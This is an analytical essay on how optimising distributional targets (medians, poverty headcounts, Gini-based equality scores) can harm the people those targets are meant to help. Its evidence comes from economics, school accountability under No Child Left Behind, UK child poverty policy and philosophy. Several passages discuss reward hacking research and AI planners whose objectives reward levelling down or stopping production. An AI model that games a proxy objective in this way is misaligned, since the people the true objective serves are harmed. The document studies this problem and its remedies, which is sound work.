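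The assumption can be checked for a given welfare function, such as the sum of the square roots of people's shares. If a fraction p of the population shares everything equally and the rest hold nothing, this sum is √p times its value under equal shares. In a large population, maximising the median leaves about half the people with nothing, so the sum is about 71 per cent of its maximum. Maximising the tenth percentile gives about 95 per cent. The allocation (10, 15, 20, 25, 30) already reaches 98 per cent, so fully maximising either statistic from there would do more harm than good.

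Actual Balance still fails in a large population with this welfare function, because it refers to a single feature and no individual affects welfare enough to satisfy the condition. In a population of 100, with twenty people at each of those five holdings, leaving one person with nothing and dividing the total equally among the other 99 reaches 99.5 per cent, which is better than the start. The condition has to apply to groups as large as the one the target leaves out. This also suits a quantile better, since nobody knows in advance who will be in that group.

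All of these results describe the final allocation, which the optimiser can reach by different routes. In the five-person example, if the optimiser first takes from the richer two, the sum of square roots rises slightly, from 21.98 to 22.04, as the median goes from 20 to 25. The sum then falls to 17.32 at the highest median. If the optimiser first takes from the poorer two, the sum falls from the beginning. A designer who saw only the start of the first route would have good evidence that the median was a reliable proxy for the sum.

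### Proxies that cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether any proxy is safe however an optimiser pursues it. They study agents that follow policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random, and reward functions, which score what happens. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

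One pair of allocations shows that a median is hackable. Moving from (2, 4, 12) to (1, 5, 12) raises the median from 4 to 5 but lowers the sum of square roots from 6.88 to 6.70.

Their Theorem 1 is much more general and applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly one in which an agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Otherwise, some small adjustment raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other, because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Considering only policies that come close to maximising the proxy does not avoid the problem.

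Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make stronger assumptions and show when utility must fall, whereas Skalse and colleagues show only that a bad pair of policies exists. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, good objectives count as hackable along with bad ones. For example, the sum of square roots prefers (0, 17) to (4, 4), but the sum of cube roots prefers (4, 4). Each is therefore hackable as a proxy for the other, although with a fixed total both are highest at equal shares. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

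"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when an agent has only a finite list of policies, every true reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it (Theorem 2). The paper's example is a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that leaves out one room is unhackable, but one that leaves out two makes the robot prefer cleaning the one mentioned room to cleaning both of the others. The paper explains that omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing mentioned. A target that omits half a population falls far short of that standard.

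The median is unhackable on the harmless kind of list described earlier, where for any two options, one leaves everyone at least as well off as the other does. The theorem guarantees that each list has a safe proxy, but a designer still has to find it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects Theorem 2 by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of just two policies always lie on one line, and any proxy that distinguishes between the two must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The paper also derives Theorem 1 from a broader result that covers an agent with the right objective but a slightly wrong model of its environment. A planner with the right welfare function could therefore still rank two tax schedules in the wrong order because it mispredicted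 how people would respond.

Limiting how far ahead the agent plans can keep such mistakes small. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most δ. If the agent plans fewer than √(ε/δ) steps ahead, the true and predicted rankings cannot favour different options by more than ε each. With δ at 0.01 and ε at 1, this holds for plans of fewer than 10 steps.

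Other researchers use a less strict definition of hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a version by Laidlaw and colleagues that considers only proxies correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. In this version, a proxy is hackable if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same idea of correlation to train policies against a set of plausible proxies.

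This definition separates good distributional targets from bad ones. Suppose the reference policy leaves the five people with their original holdings on average, with small variations that make the proxies correlate with the sum of square roots. Maximising the median lowers that sum from about 22 to 17.3, so the median is hackable. The sum of cube roots is not hackable, because maximising it gives everyone an equal share, which also maximises the sum of square roots.

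## What happens when the target is the share of people above a line?

An optimiser told to get as many people as possible above a line helps the people who need the fewest resources to reach it. It neglects anyone too far below the line, and if it can take their resources, it uses them to lift other people over it. The line may be a poverty line, a pass mark or a fraction of the median.

### A quantile target read the other way

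A headcount target is a quantile target that fixes the holding and lets the share of people vary. The share of people holding at least z reaches s exactly when the (1 − s) quantile reaches z. Among five people, for example, at least three hold 20 units or more exactly when the third-smallest holding, the median, is at least 20.

The limit on quantiles therefore also gives a limit on headcounts. If n people share R units and nobody can hold less than b, the number who can reach a line z above b is the largest whole number that does not exceed

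(R − nb) / (z − b)

or n, if n is smaller. With five people, 100 units and a floor of zero:

| Line | Most people who can reach it | Units left over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 25 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 40 |

Maximising a median always leaves people at the floor, but maximising a headcount does so only if the line is too high for everyone to reach. If the line is no higher than the mean, an optimiser that can redistribute freely gets everyone to it. If the line is above the mean, somebody has to stay below it, and giving that person anything doesn't raise the score. With five people, 100 units and a line at 60, only one person can reach the line, and the score is the same whether the optimiser splits the remaining 40 units among the other four or gives them all to that one person.

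Few anti-poverty programmes can redistribute freely. Most have a fixed budget that is too small to lift everyone above the line, so the measure the designer chooses determines who gets the money.

### Where the budget goes

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, work out how a policymaker should spend a fixed budget to minimise measured poverty. They assume that the policymaker knows everyone's income and can pay any amount to any poor person. They compare the headcount with a family of measures that Foster, Greer and Thorbecke introduced in 1984. For a poverty line z and a population of n, these measures add up a term for each poor person i with income yᵢ:

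P_α = (1/n) Σ ((z − yᵢ) / z)^α

The fraction in brackets is the person's shortfall as a share of the line. If α is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the measure is the headcount. If α is 1, it is the poverty gap, which adds up the shortfalls. If α is 2, someone with twice the shortfall counts four times as much.

The best policy changes abruptly at α = 1. When α is below 1, as it is for the headcount, the policymaker should spend the whole budget on the richest of the poor, starting with the person closest to the line. When α is above 1, the policymaker should spend it all on the poorest, raising their incomes to a common level. When α is exactly 1, every way of spending the budget is equally good as long as nobody receives more than they need to reach the line.

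Suppose a population consists of five poor people with incomes of 4, 6, 10, 16 and 18, the line is 20 and the budget is 6.

| Policy | Incomes | Number below the line | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any spending | 4, 6, 10, 16, 18 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.286 |
| Richest of the poor first | 4, 6, 10, 20, 20 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.276 |
| Poorest first | 8, 8, 10, 16, 18 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.204 |
| Richest first, also taking from the poorest | 0, 0, 20, 20, 20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.400 |

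A policymaker who minimises the headcount chooses the second row and gives nothing to the three poorest people. If α is 2, the third row is best, although everyone in it is still poor.

Bourguignon and Fields exclude the last row by assuming that no transfer is negative. They point out that without this rule, the policymaker could lower the headcount further by taking from the poorest and giving to the richest of those still in poverty. In the example, the poorest two people hold 10 units between them, exactly what the middle person needs to reach the line. Moving those units gives (0, 0, 20, 20, 20), the same allocation an optimiser would choose to maximise the median of the 60 units.

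The rule is realistic for a programme that only hands out money. But Bourguignon and Fields also allow taxes to finance the budget, in which case the incomes in their problem are after-tax incomes. A government could therefore tax the poorest heavily, use the revenue to lift others over the line and still satisfy the rule in its spending programme. The rule protects the poorest only if it applies to taxes and payments together.

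The poverty gap does little to prevent this, because it is 0.40 in all three rows after the budget is spent. Moving a unit from one poor person to another leaves the total shortfall unchanged. Only a measure with α above 1 rules out the last row.

### Combining the headcount with the depth of poverty

In 1976 Amartya Sen proposed an index that combines the number of poor people with how poor they are and how unequal they are. If H is the share of the population below the line, I is the average shortfall among the poor as a fraction of the line, and G is the Gini coefficient among the poor, then

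S = H [I + (1 − I) G]

Bourguignon and Fields show that a policymaker who minimises S will favour the poorest only in some circumstances, even though gains to the poorest reduce both I and G. In their example, ten people in a population of 100 are poor and the poverty line is $20. One of the ten has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10, exactly enough to lift two people to the line.

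| Policy | Incomes of the ten people | Sen index |
|---|---|---|
| Before any spending | 0.10; eight at 10; 19.90 | 0.0589 |
| All to the poorest | nine at about 10.02; 19.90 | 0.0494 |
| All to the richest of the poor | 0.10; seven at 10; two at 20 | 0.0493 |
| Mixed | nine at about 10.01; one at 20 | 0.0450 |

The mixed policy wins because lifting the richest poor person over the line costs only 10 cents, while lifting the next person over would cost $10. Giving the remaining $10 to the person who has 10 cents improves the index more.

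That result is sensible, but the feature of the index that produces it can also work against the poorest. Lifting someone from just below the line to the line reduces S by a definite amount, however small the payment, whereas with α above 1 the reduction in P_α shrinks towards zero as the payment does.

Now suppose there is no budget and the policymaker may take from the poor. They could take the last 10 cents from the poorest person and give it to the person with $19.90. One person now has nothing, eight have $10 and one has escaped poverty. Although the Sen index contains a Gini coefficient, this transfer improves the index, lowering it from 0.0589 to 0.0544, because the recipient no longer counts as poor.

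### When the line itself matters

Sometimes it is reasonable to value crossing the line itself. In *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers* (1997), the same economists, Fields and Bourguignon, distinguish the loss from being poor at all from the further loss from being deeper in poverty. They cite Adam Smith, who wrote that a respectable day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone a penny short of the price of a shirt suffers the full shame, so the last penny matters far more than the one before it. The economists give diet as another example, since too little food can do lasting damage to health.

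Some poverty measures add a fixed loss, δ, for anyone below the line. An optimiser minimising such a measure can favour the poorest, the richest of the poor or a mixture, depending on how large δ is.

Suppose each poor person's loss in the earlier example is their squared shortfall, as in P₂, plus a fixed amount δ, so that a person with nothing loses 1 + δ. If the policymaker can only make payments, the whole budget should go to the poorest when δ is below about 0.12, and to the richest of the poor when it is above about 0.25. In between, the policymaker should lift one person over the line and spend the rest on the poorest two.

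If the policymaker can also take from the poor, leaving two people with nothing is best only when δ exceeds about 0.67. Merely being below the line would then have to be at least two thirds as bad as falling from the line to nothing. That is hard to believe about an income line that a statistical office chose for convenience, though it might be true of a medicine that works only at its full dose. A plain headcount is more extreme still, because it counts only the fixed loss from being below the line.

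### What schools did with a pass mark

Schools provide unusually good evidence on headcount targets because the people pursuing the target can direct their effort at individuals. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 (NCLB) required American states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade. Each state chose a pass mark, called the proficiency standard, and schools with too few proficient pupils faced increasingly severe sanctions.

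Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, model a school under such a system. Pupil i has ability αᵢ, receives extra instruction eᵢ and scores

tᵢ = eᵢ + αᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is measurement error. The district makes sure that every pupil gets a minimum of teaching, so eᵢ cannot be negative. Extra instruction costs c per unit, and the school suffers a penalty Ψ that rises with the number of pupils expected to fail, and rises faster as that number grows. The school minimises the penalty plus the cost of the extra teaching.

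One more unit of help for a pupil is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected penalty by at least c. It barely reduces the penalty for a pupil who is almost certain to pass or for one far below the pass mark. Helping the weaker pupil enough to make a difference may take more teaching than a pass is worth to the school. Roughly speaking, if a pass is worth ten hours of teaching, the school will help a pupil who needs four hours but not one who needs fifteen.

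The school gives extra help to a band of pupils. The weakest pupils in the band get the most, because the school brings everyone in it up to the same expected score. Pupils below the band may get no extra help. The minimum of teaching plays the same role as the ban on negative transfers in Bourguignon and Fields's problem. Neal and Schanzenbach note that schools could directly harm other pupils if they instead redesigned whole lessons for those near the pass mark.

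Neal and Schanzenbach tested the model on two reforms in Chicago. In 1996, the city introduced a system that put elementary schools on probation mainly according to how many pupils read at or above the national norm. In 2002, NCLB introduced possible sanctions based on the Illinois state test, which had previously had few consequences.

For the 2002 reform, they looked at 19,651 pupils who took the fifth-grade test that year. They predicted each pupil's score from their third-grade results, using the relationship between the two tests among 18,305 pupils who had reached fifth grade a year earlier. They then sorted the pupils into ten groups by third-grade achievement and compared each group's average actual score with its average predicted score. The differences are below, in points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

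| Third-grade achievement | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2nd | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 3rd | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| 4th | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| 5th | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| 6th | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| 7th | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| 8th | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| 9th | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Highest tenth | +0.8 | 0.0 |

The sixth group gained the most, about 0.14 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.09 in reading. The bottom two groups gained essentially nothing, and the lowest tenth did slightly worse than expected in mathematics. Without the reform, pupils in those two groups would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching either pass mark.

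Fifth-graders tested in 1998, two years after Chicago introduced its own system, showed a similar pattern. Several groups in the middle gained about 0.1 grade equivalents, or roughly a month of schooling, while the estimated gains at both ends were zero or negative. The pattern was clearer in reading, which counted most towards probation.

Sixth-graders in 1998 had a further reason to work, because those who scored below a much lower mark had to attend summer school and might have to repeat the year. Even pupils in the lowest tenth had almost a 20 per cent chance of reaching that mark in each subject. Gains were larger in every group than among fifth-graders, exceeding 0.2 grade equivalents in the third and fourth groups, and the very bottom showed some sign of improvement. This fits the idea that help goes to people who can reach the line. But the pupils themselves faced the threat of summer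 school, so some of the gain may have come from their own effort.

Neal and Schanzenbach had no direct measure of teachers' effort, and the Illinois test was too new for them to check whether the gaps between the groups were already changing before 2002. However, the pattern did not appear when they compared two later cohorts that had both taken their tests under NCLB. The model also doesn't explain the third group's gain in 1998, since fewer than 5 per cent of its pupils would normally have met either of the standards used to judge schools.

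Accounts from inside schools make the mechanism more believable. Neal and Schanzenbach cite case studies in Texas, Chicago and England in which staff deliberately shifted help towards pupils near a threshold, a practice researchers call educational triage. They also quote a staff member at a Maryland school who described instructions to cross off the pupils who would never pass and those who would pass anyway, and concentrate on the rest.

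NCLB required every pupil to be proficient by 2014, but that deadline was too distant to prevent this. A headcount target of 100 per cent is the same as requiring the lowest score to reach the line, but an eighth-grader reading at fifth-grade level in 2002 would have left the school long before 2014. The school could meet its targets for the next few years without that pupil, so the requirement gave it no reason to help.

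Some states gave schools partial credit for pupils who passed a lower mark, or judged schools by their pupils' average improvement. Neal and Schanzenbach think such systems weaken the incentive to concentrate on one group, but in their model a school might still leave some pupils out. If each extra point takes the same effort for every pupil, the school can stop once it has enough points, whichever pupils earned them. It has a reason to spread its help only if raising one pupil by two points takes more effort than raising two pupils by one point each.

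### Evidence against triage

National results differ considerably from Chicago's. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, Dee and Jacob (2010) found that NCLB raised younger pupils' mathematics scores by similar amounts across the range of achievement. They found no harm to the highest or lowest achievers, and no improvement in reading.

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009), an earlier version of the research, compared states that already held schools accountable for test results with states that had to start doing so under NCLB. By 2007 the law had raised average fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations, with gains at both the lower and the top percentiles. In eighth grade, the improvement was strongest at the lower percentiles, the reverse of what triage would produce if the weakest pupils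 were too far below the passing score to reach it.

Two other studies also count against the simple account in which schools concentrate on pupils near the threshold. Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* reports that in one state, pupils already above the threshold gained more than would be expected under that account, even in failing schools. Randall Reback's study of Texas found that schools directed mathematics resources at particular pupils but also made broad changes that helped very low achievers, according to a summary by the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008), *Madame Secretary Demands Triage, Randy Reback Delivers*. Neal and Schanzenbach cite Reback's work as evidence of triage, while Lauen and Gaddis (2012), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, list it among the studies that found no evidence of triage favouring the middle.

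Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Neal and Schanzenbach used the tests that decided whether schools faced sanctions. Dee and Jacob used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which has no consequences for schools, so teachers had little reason to prepare students for it. Dee and Jacob's figures also combine states with very different pass marks.

The difficulty of the pass mark probably explains more. *Measure for Measure*, a study of a large urban school district, found that teachers under pressure did focus on the pupils closest to the pass mark. An easier pass mark reduced inequality on the tests used to judge schools, because the pupils close to it were low achievers, while a harder one increased inequality. The study also found that teachers emphasised skills specific to those tests.

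North Carolina offers a more direct test because it raised its standards while NCLB was in force. The share of pupils rated proficient fell from 89 to 64 per cent under the new mathematics standard of 2006, and from 88 to 59 per cent under the new reading standard of 2008. Lauen and Gaddis used records of about 500,000 pupils in 1,800 schools to compare schools that had missed their NCLB target the previous year with schools that had met it. They examined how the difference between the two groups changed once the standard rose.

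In mathematics, the effect of having missed the target grew by 0.216 standard deviations for pupils near grade level, about 0.15 for those well below it and 0.11 for those well above. The weakest pupils therefore fell behind those near the line, but the estimates don't show that pressure on schools lowered the weakest pupils' scores. In reading, the effect grew by 0.068 for pupils near grade level, and the difference between them and the weakest pupils was too small to be reliable. In the published version of the study, Lauen and Gaddis (2016) report that the adverse effects on low achievers were largest in the lowest-achieving schools.

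The findings are largely compatible if schools concentrate on pupils near the line and the line's position differed between the studies. In Chicago the standard was demanding and many pupils were far below it, and the model predicts the most neglect under those conditions. Neal and Schanzenbach warned that raising standards to help disadvantaged children could put the standard out of reach for more of them. They added that this need not happen, because a higher standard also causes more failures, and if the penalty rises steeply with the number of failures, each extra pass becomes more valuable to the school.

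The damage in all these studies is much milder than in the allocation (0, 0, 20, 20, 20). Teachers cannot take knowledge from one child and give it to another, and their districts require them to teach everyone. They can, however, move their own time between children. Dee and Jacob found that they also moved it between subjects, from science and social studies towards the subjects that counted. Schools can also raise the pass rate without teaching anybody anything, by influencing who takes the test.

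### Lines that move with the median

Many official poverty lines are set at a fraction of median income, usually 50 or 60 per cent, because people need more to take part in a richer society. But with such a line, an optimiser can also reduce measured poverty by lowering the median.

If incomes are again 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 and the line is 60 per cent of the median, the line is 12 and only the poorest person is below it. The optimiser could give that person 2 units. It could also take 4 units from the middle person and give them to the richest, which produces (10, 15, 16, 25, 34). The median falls to 16 and the line to 9.6, so nobody is below the line, although the poorest person has gained nothing. Destroying the 4 units would lower the line by the same amount.

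A relative headcount can also get worse when someone in the middle becomes better off. In (12, 15, 20, 25, 30), the line is 60% of the median, or 12, and nobody is below it. If the middle person gains 1 unit, the line rises to 12.6 and the poorest person becomes poor without losing anything. The measure therefore fails monotonicity in the direction that matters most for policy.

Fewer than half of the population can be below a line set at a fraction of the median, because fewer than half are below the median. If more than half are at the floor, the median is at the floor too, and the measured poverty rate is zero. The allocation (1, 1, 1, 1, 96) therefore has no relative poverty, while the allocation that maximises the median, (0, 0, 33.3, 33.3, 33.3), has a relative poverty rate of 40 per cent. Each allocation scores perfectly on its own target, but a designer who monitored both the median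 and the poverty rate would notice either one.

### The UK child poverty target

The United Kingdom's Child Poverty Act 2010 required the government to reduce the share of children in households with less than 60 per cent of median income to under 10 per cent by 2020–21. Tony Blair had promised in 1999 to end child poverty within a generation, and his government had already used tax credits and benefits to raise the incomes of poor families with children.

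Ministers in the coalition government that took office in 2010 called this approach "poverty plus a pound". They meant that a government could claim success by moving families from just below the line to just above it, even though the families' lives had hardly changed. Bourguignon and Fields derive this policy for a headcount target.

The official figures give the charge only limited support. The number of children below the line fell from 3.4 million in 1998–99 to 2.3 million in 2010–11, or from 26 to 18 per cent of all children. The share below half the median also fell, whereas payments only to families just under the 60 per cent line would have left it unchanged.

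The policy instruments also make precise targeting unlikely. A teacher can choose which child to help after school, but the government paid tax credits by general rules, and a family far below the line qualified for at least as much as a similar family just under it. The charge is stronger as a warning about what the target would reward if ministers could target more precisely. Crossing the line also shows very little about how much a family's life has improved.

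The moving line caused a more visible problem between 2009–10 and 2010–11, when median household income fell by about 3 per cent after inflation and the poverty line fell with it. The number of children in relative poverty dropped from 2.6 million to 2.3 million, partly because of higher payments to low-income families with children and partly because the median had fallen. A recession had moved the country closer to its legal target, though nobody had lowered the median to improve the statistic.

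The Act partly guarded against this with a separate target for absolute poverty. The line for that target was set at 60 per cent of the 2010–11 median and rose only with prices, so a later fall in the median could not help a government meet it. In 2016 Parliament repealed all the Act's income targets but kept a duty on ministers to publish the figures.

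## Can a perfect equality score be reached by making people poorer?

Yes, because an equality score measures the gaps between people, and an optimiser can close those gaps by making richer people poorer as well as by making poorer people richer. Philosophers call it levelling down when the better-off are made worse off and nobody gains. A mild case occurred in Britain in 2010–11, when a drop in median income helped to reduce measured child poverty.

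### What the Gini coefficient rewards

Suppose four people hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 units. The gaps within the six possible pairs add up to 100, which gives a Gini coefficient G of 0.25 and an equality score, 1 − G, of 0.75. If the optimiser divides the 100 units equally, everyone holds 25 and the score is 1. The score is also 1 if the optimiser destroys everything each person holds above 10 units, although this removes 60 units and the poorest person gains nothing. Leaving everyone with one unit would also give a score of 1.

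The Gini satisfies the transfer principle, but an optimiser can still reach a perfect equality score by making people poorer, because the principle applies only to changes that keep the total the same. The equality score fails monotonicity, the test that covers changes that reduce the total.

Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, a mathematical treatment of egalitarian ethics, derives how the Gini responds when one person gains. If n people hold a total of S, a small gain for the person at rank k, counting from the poorest, changes G per unit by

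(2k − n − 1 − nG) / (nS)

In the example, a small rise in income lowers the Gini if it goes to either of the poorest two people, doesn't change it if it goes to the third, and raises it if it goes to the richest. In a large population, the effect changes sign at a fraction (1 + G)/2 of the way up the income distribution. So in a country with a Gini of 0.40, a pay rise for anyone in the richest 30 per cent makes the equality score worse, and a pay cut for the same person improves it.

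An optimiser can also reach a target above zero by destroying units. To lower G from 0.25 to 0.20, it could move 3.3 units from the richest person to the poorest, or destroy about 9.1 of the richest person's units. Both options meet the target equally well, although the transfer takes less from the richest person. Money can usually be transferred, but health, eyesight and schooling are much harder to move from one person to another, so for these, harming the better-off may be the quickest way to equality.

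### Variance and relative mean deviation

Every common inequality measure is zero when all holdings are equal, so an optimiser can get a perfect score on any of them by reducing larger holdings to match the smallest. The measures differ in which changes improve the score before holdings are equal.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a worse objective than the Gini here because it falls when everyone's holding shrinks by the same proportion. Halving everyone's holding from (10, 20, 30, 40) to (5, 10, 15, 20) leaves the Gini at 0.25 but reduces the variance from 125 to about 31. An optimiser that minimises variance can therefore keep improving its score by shrinking everyone's holding, including the poorest person's, until nobody has anything.

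An optimiser may be able to reach perfect equality without destroying any wealth, by preventing it from being produced. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies a principal, a program that offers other programs a share of whatever they produce. These agents refuse any contract that will not cover their costs. If the principal's only aim is to minimise the variance of everyone's wealth, including its own, it can do no better than to make offers so poor that every agent refuses. Nobody then produces anything, and everyone's wealth is equal.

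Tłuczek and colleagues prevent this by adding the principal's profit to its objective, which gives the principal a reason to keep the agents working. The variance penalty may still greatly reduce wealth. In one of their simulated economies, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 1 cut the variance from 2,162 to 516, but total wealth fell from 306 to 152 and the poorest party's wealth from 76 to 33. The equality score rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. The size of the effect is uncertain because outcomes differed a lot between training runs, and a weight of 1.5 reduced total wealth slightly less than a weight of 1.

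Relative mean deviation, the average distance from the mean as a fraction of the mean, has a different fault. Transfers between two people on the same side of the mean don't change it, so it fails the transfer principle as well as monotonicity. For example, moving 5 units from the second person to the poorest, which gives (15, 15, 30, 40), leaves it at 0.4.

### Multiplying the total by an equality score

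The usual repair is to reward the total as well as equality, with the score

S(1 − λG)

where λ, a number the designer chooses, sets how heavily inequality counts. When λ is 1, the score is the total multiplied by 1 − G.

Whether this stops levelling down depends on λ. To see why, consider how often each person's holding appears in the sum of the gaps between pairs. The person at rank k is the richer member of k − 1 pairs and the poorer member of n − k pairs. Their holding xₖ is therefore added k − 1 times and subtracted n − k times, which comes to 2k − n − 1 times overall. Since S × G is the sum of the gaps divided by n,

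S(1 − λG) = Σₖ [1 − λ(2k − n − 1)/n] xₖ

The expression in square brackets is the rank weight, and it depends only on a person's rank. It is lowest for the richest person, where k = n and the weight is 1 − λ(n − 1)/n. The score never falls when someone gains as long as this weight is not negative, which means that

λ ≤ n / (n − 1)

Wei proves this condition as the No Leveling Down Theorem. For four people, the limit on λ is 4/3. λ must be strictly below the limit for every gain to raise the score, a property called full monotonicity.

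The table applies three values of λ to the holdings 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| λ | Rank weights, poorest to richest | Score at the start | Score after destroying 10 of the richest person's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75, 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 | 75 | 72.5 |
| 4/3 | 2, 1.33, 0.67, 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 50 | 55 |

With λ at 2, destroying a quarter of the richest person's holding raises the score from 50 to 55. Changing that holding doesn't affect the score if λ is 4/3, as long as the person remains the richest.

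A higher λ also makes it worthwhile to make more people poorer. Making each of the richest j people poorer by the same amount raises the score if λ is greater than n/(n − j). In a large population with λ at 2, an optimiser that could only make people poorer would raise the score by bringing everyone above the median down to it.

If the optimiser can make transfers without loss, it gains nothing by making people poorer. Equal shares of 25 score 100 for every value of λ, and no allocation of 100 units or fewer scores more. The optimiser might make people poorer if transfers are impossible or waste most of what they move.

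The limit also falls towards 1 as the population grows. A designer who tested λ = 4/3 on four simulated people would see no levelling down, but in a country of millions the same setting would reward cutting the richest quarter's holdings to the 75th percentile.

With some inequality measures, whether levelling down raises the score also depends on the unit of measurement. Wei compares six people holding 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 with six people holding 1 each, using variance in place of G and setting λ to 1. The first group scores 6.03 and the second 6. If the unit becomes ten times smaller, so that every 1 becomes a 10, the first group scores about −902 and the second 60. The change of unit alone turns levelling down from a small loss into a large gain. The Gini avoids this because it stays the same when every holding is multiplied by the same number.

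### A national index of this kind

Some economists already propose scoring whole countries this way. *GAGI* (2026) multiplies GDP per capita by 1 − G, divides by consumer prices and compares the result with its value in a base year. It presents the index as a way for governments, regulators and firms to judge whether the gains from automating work with AI are widely shared. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) uses the same index in arguing that AI governance should be treated as a constrained optimisation problem, which would bring the index closer to being an objective.

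The proof that the formula is safe with λ at 1, for a population of any size, requires the total and the Gini to be calculated from the same list of holdings. GDP and a Gini of household incomes don't meet this condition, because GDP includes items that household incomes leave out, such as profits that companies keep. Suppose GDP is 1.5 times total household income and G is 0.40. An extra pound of income for the richest person then adds 60p to the score through GDP and takes away about 90p through the Gini. A gain for anyone in the richest tenth lowers the score, even before any adjustment for prices. A designer could restore the guarantee by multiplying 1 − G by mean household income instead.

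### Equality times productivity

*The AI Economist* (2020) trains an AI planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. The planner's main objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins that the workers hold, and for N workers the paper defines equality as

1 − G × N/(N − 1)

The rescaling makes equality exactly 0 when one worker owns everything, whereas 1 − G would be 1/N. It also sets λ to exactly the highest value that the theorem allows. The objective is therefore a rank-weighted sum, and the weight at rank k is

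2(N − k) / (N − 1)

The weights fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest worker to 0 for the richest. With four workers they are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, as in the middle row of the table.

A simpler way to calculate this score is to average what the poorer worker holds across every pair of workers, then multiply by the number of workers. For holdings of 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the poorer workers in the six pairs hold 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30. The average is 16.7, and multiplying by four gives the score of 66.7. The richest worker is never the poorer member of a pair, so their coins are never counted.

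This objective does not reward levelling down, but it also does not discourage wasting coins that the richest worker would otherwise keep. If one worker holds all the coins, the score is 0 whether there are 1,000 coins or only one. A coin that the richest worker keeps adds nothing to the score, while a coin that the planner collects in tax and divides equally among all four workers adds 1. The planner therefore values the richest worker's output only for what reaches other people through taxes or trade.

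The productivity term still matters, because high taxes can discourage everyone from working. *The AI Economist* reports that complete redistribution produced almost perfect equality but so little output that the combined score was low. An equality score alone would have ranked that policy at or near the top.

### Parfit's levelling-down objection

Most people would reject an objective that rewarded destroying wealth for no one's benefit. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting equality would be good in any way, and the answer affects what a designer should put in the objective.

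Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, gives the name telic egalitarians to people who believe that it is bad in itself if some are worse off than others, because their belief is about which outcomes are better. Suppose a natural disaster takes away all the extra resources of the better-off and leaves everybody as badly off as the poorest. The inequality has disappeared, so telic egalitarians must say that the disaster was in one way a change for the better. They must say the same about blinding everyone who can see, even if this does nothing for the blind. The levelling-down objection is that these conclusions are absurd.

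The objection does not apply to redistribution, because somebody gains. Parfit imagines that all children are born as twins, one of whom is always blind, and that surgeons could give each blind twin one of the sighted twin's eyes. He is inclined to think a policy of doing this would be justified. He is more confident that it would be in one way better if everyone had one eye than if half had two and half had none.

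An egalitarian could reply that levelling down is bad overall because wellbeing matters as well as equality. Parfit (2012) argues that this doesn't answer the objection, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome. A critic who sees nothing good in blinding people for the sake of equality will not be satisfied to hear that the bad effects outweigh the good one.

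Parfit also separates strong egalitarians from moderate ones. Strong egalitarians think that a rise in inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when nobody loses. Moderates think that in such cases the gain to some people always outweighs the loss of equality. For the score S(1 − λG), the boundary between the two views is the limit n/(n − 1), so a designer with moderate views needs λ below it. A designer who uses 1 − G alone has chosen what Parfit calls pure egalitarianism, under which only equality matters, however badly off people are.

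The formula does not fit every moderate view. Parfit suggests that a moderate might prefer everyone at a wellbeing of 100 to half at 70 and half at 200. In a large population, λ cannot exceed 1 without rewarding levelling down. At λ = 1 the equal outcome scores 100 per person and the unequal one 102.5, and lower values of λ favour the unequal one even more. A designer who shares that moderate's judgement needs steeper rank weights. One option is to use the expected wellbeing of the worst-off of three people drawn at random. The unequal outcome then scores 86.25, below the equal outcome's 100, and the score still never falls when someone gains.

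### Temkin's reply

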